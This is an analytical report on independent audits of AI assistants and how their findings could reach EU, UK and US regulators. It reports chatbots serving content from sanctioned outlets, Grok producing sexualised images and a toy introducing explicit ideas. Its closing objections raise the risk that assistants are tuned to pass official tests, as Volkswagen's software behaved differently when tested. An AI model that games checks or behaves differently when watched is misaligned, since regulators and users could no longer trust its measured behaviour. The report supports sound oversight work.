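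They repeated the invitation in the October study, whose foreword also mentions that the EBU "is talking to Big Tech companies" for its members.

Soon after the study, the same two bodies and FIPP, a trade association for magazine publishers, launched the Facts In : Facts Out campaign. Its central demand is that AI systems stop distorting the news they take in. Liz Corbin, the EBU's director of news, complained in FIPP's *Join the call for truth in AI with FACTS IN : FACTS OUT* that the AI industry "is not making that a priority". She also told InPublishing that the campaign was "not about finger-pointing" and that the organisers wanted a meaningful dialogue.

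As of early December 2026, no AI company seems to have publicly accepted the invitation to a formal dialogue. Private talks may still have achieved something, and a company's engineers could have worked through the broadcasters' Toolkit without saying so, but outsiders can't tell without a published agreement or a third round of tests.

### Do audits cause improvement?

The best evidence comes from face analysis. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). Each product had to classify the people in 1,270 photographs of members of parliament as male or female. All three made by far the most mistakes on women with darker skin.

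Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 (%) | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 (%) | All errors, August 2018 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
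| IBM | Yes | 34.7 | 17.0 | 4.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 | 6.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 | 8.7 |

All three named companies had released new versions by then, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Both unnamed companies did worse than all three named ones. This is what one would expect if public criticism had pushed the named companies to act.

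The comparison is weak because Amazon and Kairos have no 2017 results, and they may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. With only five companies, the three named ones would take the top three places one time in ten even if naming made no difference and the order was random. The researchers also did not choose the named companies at random, and bigger companies may find it easier to improve.

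I would not, on those grounds, dismiss the result.

Face++ cut its error rate for darker-skinned women from 34.5% to 4.1% in little more than a year, a large drop for routine progress. It is less certain how widely the improvement extended, because the retest used the same photographs and task. Raji, Gebru and colleagues warned in *Saving Face* (2020) that a narrow audit can lead companies to improve only on what it measures.

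Amazon objected to the 2019 results, partly because the researchers had tested an older version of its product. In June 2020 it suspended police use of its face recognition for a year, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police without a national law, and IBM left the general face recognition business. These decisions came during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, so the audits were at most part of the reason.

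### A comparison group for AI assistants

The broadcasters' study has no comparison companies like Amazon and Kairos. The EBU and BBC named all four assistants they tested and did not put the questions to others, such as Claude or Meta AI. They cannot add that comparison now because the companies have replaced their spring 2025 versions.

A coalition could use its next round to check whether publicly naming assistants leads to improvements. It could test eight assistants, publish results for only four chosen at random, and publish everything after a second round. If naming had no effect, the chance of every named assistant improving more than every unnamed one would be one in 70. With only four assistants, two of them named, the chance would be one in six, which is too high for the result to prove much.

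Withholding results is hard to justify when the faults are dangerous. A coalition could reasonably wait six months to reveal that an assistant leaves out links, but not that a toy tells children how to light matches. The unnamed companies would also read the report and might fix the same faults in their own products, making the audit look less effective than it was.

The coalition could also divide the questions instead of the companies, sending each company its bad answers to a random half of the questions and holding back the other half. This would also guard against narrow fixes. Suppose the fault rate then fell from 40% to 20% on the reported half and from 40% to 32% on the other half. The 12-point difference would be the effect of reporting particular answers. The 8-point fall shared by both halves could be ordinary progress or a broader improvement prompted by the audit, and the coalition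 could not separate the two with this design.

It is also unclear whether AIMAC, the accessibility benchmark, has led companies to change their models. No model maker appears to have publicly credited it with a change. OpenAI's good later results are weak evidence of its influence, because OpenAI's models already led the table. If the faults that AIMAC counts declined faster than those that only Microsoft's hand-written tests detect, that would suggest some influence, though a company might have started using the free checker that AIMAC uses for its own reasons.

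### Legal and practical risks for auditors

Technical barriers can hinder testers before they publish anything. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics wrote 3,515 prompts for Bing Chat but could use only 867, about a quarter, partly because Microsoft's checks for automated visitors kept interrupting them. Microsoft may not have had auditors in mind when it installed those checks.

The terms of service can be a bigger problem. OpenAI's, for example, forbid users to extract output automatically or get around safety measures, and a large audit may need to do either. The broadcasters typed their questions by hand, so they ran less risk than a group using software.

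The best-known lawsuit concerns a social network rather than an AI assistant. In July 2023 X Corp, which owns the former Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its research into hate speech on the platform. X claimed that the research had cost it millions of dollars and broken its terms, which prohibited "scraping the Services without the prior consent of Twitter". In its order in *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the terms did not define scraping.

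The judge dismissed X's suit against the non-profit CCDH in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (quoted in Kolodny, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*). X appealed, arguing that the judge had wrongly turned a "vanilla breach of contract" claim into a defamation claim (MLex, *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case*, 2024).

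The appeal court heard the case on 30 September 2026 and had not ruled when the Knight First Amendment Institute, which sides with the CCDH, last updated its account. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the judges seemed sceptical of X's arguments and that one doubted the CCDH could be liable for publishing true information. Even if the CCDH wins, it will have spent more than three years defending itself, and a smaller group might have given up. X is also suing Media Matters, another American watchdog, in Ireland. *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules* (Varona, 2025) explains that in December 2025 the same appeal court lifted an order that had blocked that case.

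Governments can put pressure on auditors too. In December 2025 the US State Department imposed visa bans on Imran Ahmed, the CCDH's chief executive, and four other Europeans, accusing them of trying to make American platforms censor speech. A federal judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining Ahmed, who lives in the United States. In February 2026 NewsGuard sued the Federal Trade Commission, arguing that the agency was punishing the company for its ratings of news sites. The CCDH and NewsGuard both test chatbots, though neither dispute began with a chatbot test.

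Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). AI companies would promise not to sue or close the accounts of researchers who test their products in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. Software companies already make similar promises to people who report security flaws. The proposal's main limitation is that it is voluntary, so the companies most inclined to sue are the least likely to sign. It also would not protect researchers from visa bans.

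### The companies' case

One fair complaint from AI companies is that an audit can be out of date on the day it comes out, as the broadcasters' audit was for ChatGPT. Still, a company that believes its new version is better can run the published questions on it and release the answers.

Companies can also object to unusual prompts, such as the broadcasters' instruction to use their own articles. PIRG's researchers conceded that a child is unlikely to say "kink" to a teddy bear, but CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* reports that they were surprised when the bear kept introducing explicit ideas they had not mentioned.

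The complaint about timing is probably the easiest to resolve. A company that first sees the bad answers on publication day cannot investigate them properly, and may only be able to offer a general statement. AlgorithmWatch showed Microsoft some of its prompts in advance and got a more specific reply as a result. However, a company with advance notice might correct those answers just before readers try them. Auditors can deal with this by saving dated copies of everything, sending the company a sample two weeks ahead, and printing its reply beside the results. The company could also check its records to find which version gave each answer, which outside auditors usually cannot do.

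## How audit findings could reach regulators

An AI company can ignore an audit, and in most cases a regulator can too. The table lists eight ways to bring outside findings to an authority in the EU, Britain or the United States. Only two require the authority to decide anything by a fixed date, and one of those is a request for data rather than action.

| Route | Who may submit | What the authority must do | Deadline | What the submission needs |
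|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act: complaint (Article 53) | Users of the service, or a body acting for them | Assess it and, where appropriate, pass it on | None | An alleged breach of the Act |
| EU Digital Services Act: data access (Article 40) | Researchers at a research organisation | Decide whether to demand the data from the company | 80 working days | Proof of independence, funding, data security and need |
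| EU AI Act: complaint (Article 85) | Anyone | Take it into account | None | Grounds to believe that somebody broke the Act |
| EU AI Act: qualified alert (Article 90) | The Commission's scientific panel only | Nothing, though the Commission may investigate | None | A reasoned account of a concrete risk at EU level |
| EU consumer cooperation regulation: external alert (Article 27) | Approved consumer bodies and some others | Nothing | None | Correct, up-to-date information on a suspected breach |
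| UK super-complaint (Enterprise Act, section 11) | Designated consumer bodies | Publish a reasoned response | 90 days | A reasoned case that a market is significantly harming consumers |
| European Accessibility Act (Articles 23 and 29) | Consumers, and bodies with a legitimate interest | Follow up the complaint | Set by each country | A failure to meet the accessibility requirements |
| US consumer law | Anyone | Nothing | None | Facts that suggest an unfair or deceptive practice |

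### Most wrong answers break no law

Copilot named Pope Francis as the current pope after his death, but no law in Europe or the United States requires a chatbot to identify the current pope correctly.

Some wrong answers are unlawful because of the people or businesses they hurt. On 28 May 2026, a Munich court held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, in a case brought by two publishing houses (Digital Policy Alert, *Lawsuit concerning false AI-generated statements in AI Overviews*, 2026). The court reasoned that Google could not treat the Overviews as somebody else's words because they contained "independent, new, and substantive statements" (The Decoder, *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law*). Google plans to appeal. EU data protection law also requires companies to keep personal data accurate, which gives a person a ground for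 complaint if a chatbot falsely says they committed a crime.

Other answers can be unlawful even if every word is correct. An assistant that accurately reproduces an article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, for a reader in France may still breach EU sanctions. Similarly, a shop's web page can describe a kettle accurately but breach accessibility law because a blind customer cannot use the page to buy it.

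The headline figures of most audits are therefore poorly suited to a regulator's needs. The broadcasters' 45% includes both answers with invented quotations and answers with missing links, and a missing link is generally lawful. A regulator needs to know which answers broke which rule, so a coalition that wants official action would do well to sort its findings by rule before publishing them.

### The Digital Services Act

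The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as risks to elections, fundamental rights and media pluralism.

ChatGPT joined this group on 31 August 2026, when the Commission designated it a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The designation may not cover everything people do with ChatGPT. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation is based on the 159.1 million people who use the search function, and that in many conversations ChatGPT never searches the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue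 that OpenAI might have to assess the chat function anyway, as a "related system". Auditors should therefore record whether ChatGPT searched before it answered, because this could determine whether the designation covers the answer.

Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode come under the DSA as parts of Google Search. Google told Italy's communications regulator that they were features of its search engine and not separate services (AGCOM's *Delibera N. 104/26/CONS* (2026)). Grok is covered partly through X, the social network that contains it. ChatGPT appears to be the only stand-alone assistant with its own designation, so a complaint that Claude or Perplexity had not assessed its systemic risks could not cite a duty to do so.

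Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, a regulator that receives complaints. Under the rule reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, users complain to the coordinator in their own country. That coordinator assesses the complaint and may send it to the coordinator in the country where the company is established, usually Ireland for large technology companies. Both sides have a right to put their case and to be told how the complaint is progressing. *Recital 149* adds that users can ask an organisation to complain for them, so a consumer group can complain without claiming that it was misled itself.

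Only the Commission can enforce the systemic-risk duties, but a national coordinator who suspects a breach can ask it to investigate. Under Article 65, which AGCOM quotes in full, the request must set out the facts, the provisions at stake and what shows that the breach is systemic. A coalition's work could be most useful for this last requirement, because finding the same fault in 14 languages is some evidence of a systemic problem, whereas bad answers found by one newsroom are only anecdotal.

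The Commission can then use powers that outside auditors lack. Under the Council of the EU's text of the Act, it can demand documents, inspect premises, appoint independent experts to help, and order a company to explain its algorithms. It can also fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. If it finds a breach of the systemic-risk duties, the company must also draw up an action plan that includes an independent audit and names the auditor, the method and the timing.

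### Getting data from the company

Outside testers usually cannot tell how many people received a bad answer. Article 40(4) of the DSA gives some of them a way to find out by letting "vetted" researchers request a large service's internal data to study systemic risks. For example, a coalition might ask OpenAI how often people put election questions to ChatGPT, and in what share of cases it searched the web before answering.

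Vetting is demanding. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists affiliation to a research organisation, independence from commercial interests and disclosure of funding among the conditions. Applicants must also protect the data, show that they need it and promise to publish their results free of charge. A university easily qualifies as a research organisation, but Which? and Radio France probably would not, because research is not their main purpose.

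Article 40(12) offers a route with fewer conditions, for data that anyone can see on the service. Researchers need not belong to a research organisation, but they must still be independent of commercial interests (European Commission, 2025). That condition is awkward for broadcasters, who compete with AI assistants for audiences, and for consumer organisations that sell subscriptions. The simplest solution is for a university to hold the data and run the analysis, with coalition members supplying questions and graders.

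It is unclear what "publicly accessible" data means for a chatbot, which writes most of its answers for one person. If the term includes answers that researchers get by questioning it, the rule could give auditors a legal basis for collecting them automatically, which companies' terms often forbid. Nobody can test this reading on ChatGPT until its duties begin in January 2027.

*Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) warns that significant legal, technical and organisational barriers still hold back research under Article 40. However, Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning group, is using vetted access to investigate whether AI Overviews are displacing clicks to news sites.

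### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act does little about inaccurate answers from AI products. Anyone can complain to the national authority that supervises AI products on the market, but the complaint has to allege a breach, and the Act's accuracy requirement applies only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications. A coalition could therefore complain that a chatbot did not disclose that it was an AI, but not that it got an earthquake's death toll wrong. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* notes that the EU has finalised a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus on AI, so anyone drafting a complaint should check which authority now handles it.

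The Commission enforces separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a concrete risk at EU level, or about a model that may belong in the Act's most strictly regulated class. Auditors cannot send an alert themselves, but they can send their findings to the panel, which may not act on them.

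Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to respond to such an alert by demanding documents, evaluating a model itself or appointing independent experts to do so, and requiring access to the source code. It can also order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers apply to models, while coalitions mostly test products. If Copilot repeats a 2006 article because its search tool ranked it first, a regulator examining the underlying model may find nothing wrong.

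### Consumer law in the EU, Britain and the United States

Under the EU's consumer cooperation regulation, approved consumer bodies can send an external alert to the Commission and national authorities when they suspect a breach that affects several countries. The authorities are not obliged to respond, but they sometimes do. BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, sent an alert about TikTok in February 2021. After talks with the authorities, TikTok agreed in June 2022 to change several practices, including how it labels advertising.

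EU law prohibits misleading commercial practices, but a chatbot's bad advice counts as one only if it is connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, traders are responsible for everything their chatbots tell customers, so an airline is responsible when its own chatbot misstates a passenger's rights. The law is harder to apply when ChatGPT makes the same mistake about the same airline, because the airline made no statement and OpenAI was not selling a flight.

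Authorities have got round this by examining what AI companies tell users about accuracy. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against the Chinese company DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot's answers might contain made-up information. It closed the case after DeepSeek promised better warnings.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) went further in a case against Workado, which advertised 98% accuracy for its tool for detecting AI-written text. The FTC alleged in April 2025 that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text, and Workado had to stop making unsupported accuracy claims. This is the closest match I know of between an outside test and a legal breach. Auditors could copy this approach by testing the exact product and task in a company's advertisement. Perplexity's figure of 93.9% for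 its "Deep Research" mode is a possible target, though a fair test might confirm it.

Only the British route in the table obliges an authority to answer a complaint by a fixed date. A designated body, such as Which? or Citizens Advice, can tell the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that a feature of a market appears to be significantly harming consumers, and the CMA must publish a reasoned response within 90 days. In September 2018 Citizens Advice complained that companies were overcharging loyal customers for insurance, mortgages and other services. The CMA replied that December, and in 2022 the financial regulator banned insurers from charging renewing customers more than new ones.

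Which? does not appear to have made a super-complaint about AI assistants. Its tests would provide some of the evidence for one, because they covered several products and found some of the same faults in most of them. But 15 money questions cannot show how many people lost money, which the CMA would want to know. Britain also has a newer type of super-complaint, made to Ofcom, the communications regulator, about online services that cause significant harm. The law behind it mainly concerns illegal content and the protection of children, so it suits findings like PIRG's better than a mistake about a tax limit.

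Outside testers in the United States can write to the FTC or to a state's attorney general, who enforces that state's consumer law, but they have no legal right to a reply. In December 2025, more than 40 attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies about chatbots that flatter users or encourage their delusions. They asked the companies to commission independent audits and to let academics and civil society groups test systems before release, without retaliation and without needing approval to publish. The letter set a deadline in January 2026 but created no legal duty. A company that publicly agreed to the requests and then failed to follow them would be easier to sue for deception than one that never replied.

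The EU may eventually add another route. The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to update consumer law, and a post on Inside Privacy suggests that it could include a right to reach a human instead of a chatbot. The post expects the proposal in the third quarter of 2026, while the Commission's work programme put it in the fourth. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, which usually takes years, and nobody can base a complaint on the act before they do.

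### Accessibility law

The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025 to e-commerce, consumer banking, e-books and several other services. Each country must have a procedure for following up complaints, and disability organisations can support a complainant in court or before an authority.

Accessibility testers already measure something close to the legal standard, because the European technical standard draws heavily on WCAG. If they find that a payment form has unlabelled fields, they can report it to a regulator with little rewording.

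AIMAC's results would still not be enough for a complaint. The duty falls on the business that offers the service, even if an AI model wrote its website, and AIMAC's sample pages don't belong to any business. A complainant would have to find a real shop whose website has the same faults. The Act also may not cover conversations with ChatGPT, because AI assistants are not on its list of services. It is more likely to cover the page where OpenAI sells subscriptions, because selling to consumers online is e-commerce, which is on the list.

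### Where the broadcasters' study stops

Suppose that Radio France, one of the 22 broadcasters, had wanted to turn the 2025 study into a legal case.

Under the DSA, it could have complained as a user of ChatGPT to Arcom, the French coordinator, and Arcom could have asked the Commission to assess the matter. The case would have stopped there, because ChatGPT had not been designated in spring 2025 and so had no systemic-risk duties. Those duties will apply from January 2027, but only to the product as it is then. They would probably still not cover Gemini, which had by far the most sourcing problems, as a separate app.

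The AI Act complaint fails at the first step because the answers broke no rule in the Act. Radio France cannot send an external alert. A consumer organisation could send one using Radio France's data, but it would have to explain what misleading commercial practice the data revealed. The BBC cannot make a super-complaint. The consumer group Which? could make one on its behalf, but the CMA would not recognise believing that Francis is still pope as a loss to the reader. NPR could write to the FTC but might never get a reply. The study did not test accessibility.

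By early December 2026, no regulator appeared to have opened a case based on the audit findings. The United Nations dialogue that the EBU addressed in July cannot investigate or fine anyone. Advanced Television lists three requests from the EBU and its partners, none of them for an investigation. The proposal closest to an enforceable rule came from the 5Rights Foundation, a children's charity, which wanted developers to prove that AI systems affecting children are safe before selling them.

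A new round in 2027 could get further with regulators, but it would need to test ChatGPT with search on, separate unlawful answers from merely bad ones, and tie the faults to a risk that OpenAI has to assess. Harm to media pluralism is the obvious choice, since the DSA names media pluralism and the broadcasters already record which publishers an assistant cites.

### AI Overviews: a complaint that worked

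In September 2025 an alliance of German media groups and campaigners complained to the Federal Network Agency, Germany's coordinator, about Google's AI Overviews (Brooker, 2025, *German media groups file complaint against Google AI Overviews*). The alliance included journalists' and publishers' associations and AlgorithmWatch. According to heise online's *AI summaries*, its members argued that Google was using their work to build a product that kept readers away from their sites, and they wanted the Commission to open proceedings. AlgorithmWatch notes that they called the service a "Traffic Killer" in the complaint.

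Italy's newspaper publishers sent AGCOM a similar complaint that October. AGCOM questioned Google, held hearings and referred the matter to the Commission on 29 April 2026, about six and a half months after the complaint. AGCOM noted in its decision that the German agency had sent a similar request.

In its decision, AGCOM traces each referral to the publishers' complaints, so the link between complaint and official action is strong in both countries. Any link to tests of AI answers is weak, because although both complaints mention false or invented content, AGCOM relied on the publishers' data on how Overviews reduce visits to their sites. The broadcasters' study cannot have prompted either complaint, since it came out days after the Italian one and did not cover AI Overviews.

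On 14 July 2026, the joint commission of Germany's media regulators found that German media law applies to AI Overviews (Digital Policy Alert's *Commission on Licensing and Supervision issued decision finding German media law applicable*, 2026). It ruled that Google had broken transparency rules and had discriminated against journalistic sites by placing its own answers above them. It also ruled against Perplexity for missing disclosures and for having no representative in Germany. Neither ruling was based on how often the answers were wrong. Google disputes the regulators' authority and says that the European Commission and an Irish authority should handle the matter (heise online's *AI Overviews*).

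The Commission is also investigating Google under competition law, where, as DW notes, the maximum fine is 10% of worldwide revenue.

### Grok: a scandal that needed no audit

Around the start of 2026, users of X used Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, and the Commission opened DSA proceedings on 26 January.

AI Forensics analysed thousands of Grok's images early that month, and on 22 January the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Ofcom had already opened its investigation by then, and the Commission opened its own four days later, which is very little time to prepare a formal case. The images were public, victims were complaining and ministers were demanding action. The counts probably helped officials judge the scale, but I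 doubt either investigation depended on them.

### Chatbots and sanctioned Russian outlets

Content from sanctioned outlets looks like the most promising subject for auditors, because a chatbot's answer may itself be illegal. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU banned hosting or broadcasting listed outlets' content to EU audiences. Science Feedback's *Sanctioned but Thriving* (2024), a report by several organisations, found that social media platforms were failing to keep such content out. Since then, at least three groups have tested chatbots.

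The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek questions in five languages about the war. Almost a fifth of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state, many of them under EU sanctions, according to Mediaconnect's *Talking Points* (2025), which lists the work as a joint project with AFP and CASM. ISD wrote only that the results raise serious questions about whether chatbots can restrict sanctioned media. That caution is sensible, since it is unclear whether citing an outlet counts as broadcasting it.

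In July 2026 the British think tank Demos reported a test using 50 propaganda claims from a fake human rights group, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, including one that Ukraine puts dead soldiers in meat products. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) gives the results for five companies' models in English, French and German. About 17% of the answers treated the claims as legitimate or endorsed them, 31% discussed the subject without revealing that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected the claims in some way.

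OpenAI objected that the model Demos tested, GPT 4.1 Mini, was now retired and had been available only to developers. Mistral also distinguished the raw model in the test from its finished product. Both objections matter more in law than they would in a newspaper. The Commission designated ChatGPT, so an answer from a model that ChatGPT's users could not select is weak evidence of whether OpenAI is meeting its duties. Auditors also need to check which kind of EU sanction applies to an organisation before they call a citation illegal, because freezing an organisation's assets does not by itself ban its content.

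The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) came closest to a legal test. In June and August 2026 it directly asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other sanctioned outlets. The Insider reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied summaries, links and word-for-word excerpts. Gemini and Mistral's Vibe complied after repeated requests, and only Meta AI refused. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) adds that some chatbots complied even after reading pages that said the outlets were under sanctions.

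RSF's requests were not typical of what people ask, so they cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary users encounter such content. This limitation matters less in a legal case, because a ban on distributing something usually still applies when a customer asks for it. Meta AI's refusal also makes it hard for the other companies to argue that compliance is impossible.

RSF has asked the EU to investigate OpenAI and to start proceedings against the other companies. OpenAI promised to look more closely at the findings. No official case appears to have followed by early December, and the Commission could hardly punish OpenAI for breaching duties that begin in January. National authorities, which enforce sanctions, could act sooner.

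None of these is a recurring coalition audit. ISD and Demos each published one round of testing, using its own method. RSF worked alone, though its two months of testing could start a series.

### Official repeated sampling already exists

EU countries have monitored the accessibility of public-sector websites since 2020 under rules similar to those a coalition might set for its own audits. A 2018 Commission decision sets the sample sizes, tests and timetable.

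Each year a country must run a simplified check, mostly with software, on a number of websites that depends on its population:

websites = 75 + 3 for every 100,000 inhabitants

A country of 10 million people therefore checks at least 375 sites. It must also examine at least 29 sites in depth (10 plus 5% of 375, rounded up). The in-depth checks cover the home page, the login and contact pages, at least one page for each type of service, a downloadable document and some randomly chosen pages. Mobile apps have a separate quota of 6 plus one for every million inhabitants, or 16 for this country.

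The sample must cover national, regional and local bodies and a range of services, such as health, transport and tax. Countries must consult disability organisations on what to include. At least 10% of the sites must be repeats from the previous period, and at least half must be new. Every three years, each country publishes a report and sends it to the Commission.

Much of this would apply to AI assistants. A law could fix the number of questions, the mix of subjects and the share of repeats, with outside groups helping to choose the questions. Combining a large, cheap check with a small, expensive one also suits an audit that uses model judges.

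The 10% rule would need to change, because it does more to keep coverage broad than to measure trends. In the example above, it guarantees only 38 repeated sites, which is too few to tell a modest improvement from chance. Websites are also easier to sample than conversations, because everyone who opens a page sees much the same thing.

### Tips, evidence or accredited auditors

At present regulators treat audits as tips. A group publishes its findings, and an official who finds them interesting can repeat the test with legal powers. This costs the state almost nothing and leaves the auditors free to work as they choose. But no authority has to read the findings, even when 271 journalists have spent weeks on a study.

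A regulator could instead announce in advance what evidence it would accept. The standard would include saved answers, recorded settings and double grading, which make audit rounds comparable. If an audit met it, the regulator would treat the audit as a reason to open a file and reply by a fixed date. It would still let the company respond and would check a sample of answers itself. Liesenfeld explains in *The Legal Significance of Independent Research based on Article 40 DSA* that lawmakers gave researchers access to data hoping they would produce this kind of evidence. Regulators have no obligation to act on it.

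The most ambitious design would accredit auditors, pay them and give them access to the companies' systems. The DSA offers two rough precedents. The first is the yearly independent audit of compliance that very large services must already pay for. The auditor may not sell the company related services in the year before or after the audit, or audit it for more than ten years in a row. But the company picks the auditor, which coalition audits exist to avoid. The second is the Act's system for settling disputes between users and platforms outside court. According to the European Commission, a national regulator certifies the bodies that do this for up to five years, after checking their expertise and their independence from both sides.

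Accredited audits need not be expensive. If grading each of the broadcasters' 2,709 answers took two hours on average, a full round would take about 5,400 hours, or roughly a year's work for three people. Very large services already pay a supervisory fee under the DSA, but the fee is capped at a share of their profits, so a loss-making AI company might pay nothing. A fee based on the number of users would fund audits more reliably.

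| | Tips | Accepted evidence | Accredited auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a new law? | No | Probably only for a binding deadline | Yes |
| Who pays? | The auditors | The auditors | A levy or the state |
| Access to company records | None, or through Article 40 | The regulator's, during a case | The auditors' own |
| Main weakness | Regulators can ignore it | Small groups may not meet the standard | Auditors may come to depend on the state |

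The best next step seems to be for regulators to accept coalitions' audit findings as evidence. The European Commission can already appoint outside experts under the Digital Services Act, and it could publish a standard for such evidence without waiting for Parliament. Accrediting coalitions makes more sense once one has shown that it can run the same audit three or four times.

### Objections

Regulators can use audits by organisations with a stake in the findings if they check the work, which they can do when the auditors hand over every answer and not only the bad ones. AI companies will object that regulators should not rely on the companies' competitors. The broadcasters do have an obvious stake, as does a consumer group with its own AI adviser, but regulators routinely hear from interested parties. AGCOM used the publishers' traffic figures, heard Google's side and then reached its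 own conclusion. I would be stricter about accreditation. A publisher that is suing an AI company, or selling it articles, should not use public money to grade that company's products.

A more serious worry is that governments could end up judging the news. An official in Budapest, for example, should not be marking the answers to the broadcasters' question about Viktor Orbán. Removing the political questions would not solve this, because a government can also dislike a correct death toll.

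Regulators can avoid most of the danger by enforcing rules that do not require them to decide what is true. They can check whether a link leads to the page it claims to, whether a quotation appears in the source, whether a product is as accurate as the company advertises and whether the company did the legally required risk assessment. The German media regulators took this approach with Google. It leaves many false answers unpunished, but the trade-off seems worthwhile to me.

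State funding can make auditors timid. Citizens Advice receives much of its funding from the British government and still made a super-complaint that forced a government body to respond in public, which is some evidence that this doesn't always happen. The evidence from the public broadcasters is more mixed, because several European governments have used funding to put pressure on theirs. To stay independent, an accredited auditor would need a multi-year grant, the right to publish without approval and some income from other sources.

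Companies might also tune their products to an official test. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars, whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. Official testing failed to catch this for years. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, funded by a non-profit, found the excess emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads, and American regulators used their powers to make the company explain them.

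Companies would be tempted to tune their AI assistants to an official audit, and keeping the questions secret would only partly remove that temptation. The better protection is to have independent testers keep working alongside the official ones, using different questions and ordinary user accounts. If an assistant does well on the official test and badly on the independent one, the regulator can demand the company's records to find out why.
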